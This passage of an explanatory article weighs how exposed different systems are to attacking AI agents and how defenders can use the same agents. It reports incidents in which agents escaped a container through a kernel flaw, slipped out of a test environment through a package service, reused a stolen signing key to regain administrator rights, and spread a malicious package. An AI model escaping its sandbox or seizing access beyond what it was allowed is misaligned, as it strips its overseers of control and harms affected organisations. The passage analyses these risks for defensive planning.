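| Air-gapped systems | Getting in through people or files, then working without feedback | Low | Low |

Public web services are the targets most clearly at risk, because bug bounties and the accidental breaches both support that conclusion. Anyone can reach these services, and an agent can test thousands of them for little money. A service whose only flaw is a business-logic error may still be fairly safe from AI, but a site complicated enough to have such an error often has simpler flaws too.

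AISI's ranges show that an agent can complete a long attack on a company network if nobody interferes, and the breaches show that it can also get in from outside. No public test has shown whether an agent can do all this against a competent security team. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion only after the agents had spread widely, so detection has to be fast to help.

A browser or phone usually has several layers of protection, so an attacker needs a chain of flaws. OpenAI's browser experiment shows that Astra can build such a chain. Irregular's two relevant examples are less complete. In one, Astra took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's content sandbox was switched off for the test. In the other, it found a flaw that let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them, but an attacker would first have to get the app onto the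 phone. Many phones and browsers also update automatically, so an exploit may not stay useful for long.

The more likely danger to a cloud customer is that an attacker steals a credential that grants too much access, as happened at Hugging Face. The other is that an attacker rents space on the same machine and breaks the isolation between customers.

The strength of that barrier varies. Some services separate programs using containers, which share one operating system kernel, so a single kernel flaw can be enough to escape. OpenAI's agents escaped this way in July using a published flaw. In the same incident, agents also took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company, but Modal says the isolation between its customers held. Virtual machines each have their own kernel and are harder to escape, and Mythos Preview's attempt failed. Software side channels could in theory cross the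 barrier too, but AI agents have reproduced them only on prepared laboratory machines.

A hardware key store is a chip that uses a secret key on request but is designed never to release it. Banks use these chips to approve payments, and many phones contain one. AI has found flaws in the firmware and designs of similar security chips, but there seems to be no public example of an agent extracting a key from one.

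The chip also can't always stop an attacker who takes over the computer beside it from stealing money. The attacker can often get the chip to sign a false payment the same way the computer gets it to sign a real one, without ever learning the key. The chip does prevent the attacker from copying the key and using it later. That would have mattered at OpenAI, where agents in a separate test on 19 July found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and used it to make themselves administrators again.

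Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Plant operators often rely on the separation between these systems and the office network, and Cooling Tower suggests that AI can sometimes cross it. But the evidence is three successes on one small simulation with no staff watching. At a real plant, an attacker may also have to understand unusual machines and get past independent safety devices. OpenAI takes the possibility seriously enough to list disrupting industrial control systems among the disasters its safeguards should prevent, but that isn't evidence that Astra has done it.

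An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. An outside agent can't send it anything or see how it responds, so the agent loses the trial and error it depends on. Someone has to carry a file or device across, and the attack then has to work with little or no further help. There seems to be no public test of AI on this kind of attack.

The 2026 accidents show that a system can be less isolated than its owner thinks. OpenAI's test environment blocked direct internet access but allowed software packages through one service, and the agents got out through that service. Anthropic believed its test machines were offline when they weren't. Claude's malicious package ran on machines that Claude had never contacted, which suggests that staff who copy software updates into an air-gapped system could bring in a similar package.

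### Defenders have the same skills

The owner of a system can test it with the same agents an attacker would use, before the attacker does. The owner has better access, including the source code, test accounts and permission to run as many attempts as it likes, and it knows what each service is for. An outside agent can't easily infer that an electricity company's customers shouldn't refer themselves for a credit, but the company can tell its own agent.

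After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports on the flaws and fixes for them, then sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for weaknesses.

Defenders still have to fix the flaws that AI finds, and some systems take much longer to fix than others. A company can often repair its own website the same day, but a phone maker has to get millions of people to install an update. A plant may have to wait months until it can safely stop its machines, and a flaw built permanently into a chip can't be removed. AI therefore helps defenders most with systems they can change quickly. For other systems, finding more flaws may mostly add to the backlog of repairs.

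A company should usually start by closing the paths AI already handles well, even if an attack on its chips sounds more alarming. In the worked example, closing the web flaw cut the agent's chance of success from 72% to 31%, while closing the device path made almost no difference. A bank that has already closed the paths AI handles well should pay more attention to the single difficult step its safety depends on.

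AI companies try to give defenders a head start by restricting their strongest models. At launch, OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, and to expand access for defenders later. In tests with prompts meant to bypass its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admits these safeguards will also block some legitimate defensive work.

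The head start may be short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in AISI's internal tests in 2025. AISI has since found a smaller gap, based on the leading models available up to February 2026. It doesn't know whether open-weight models will catch up as quickly with the larger advances in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
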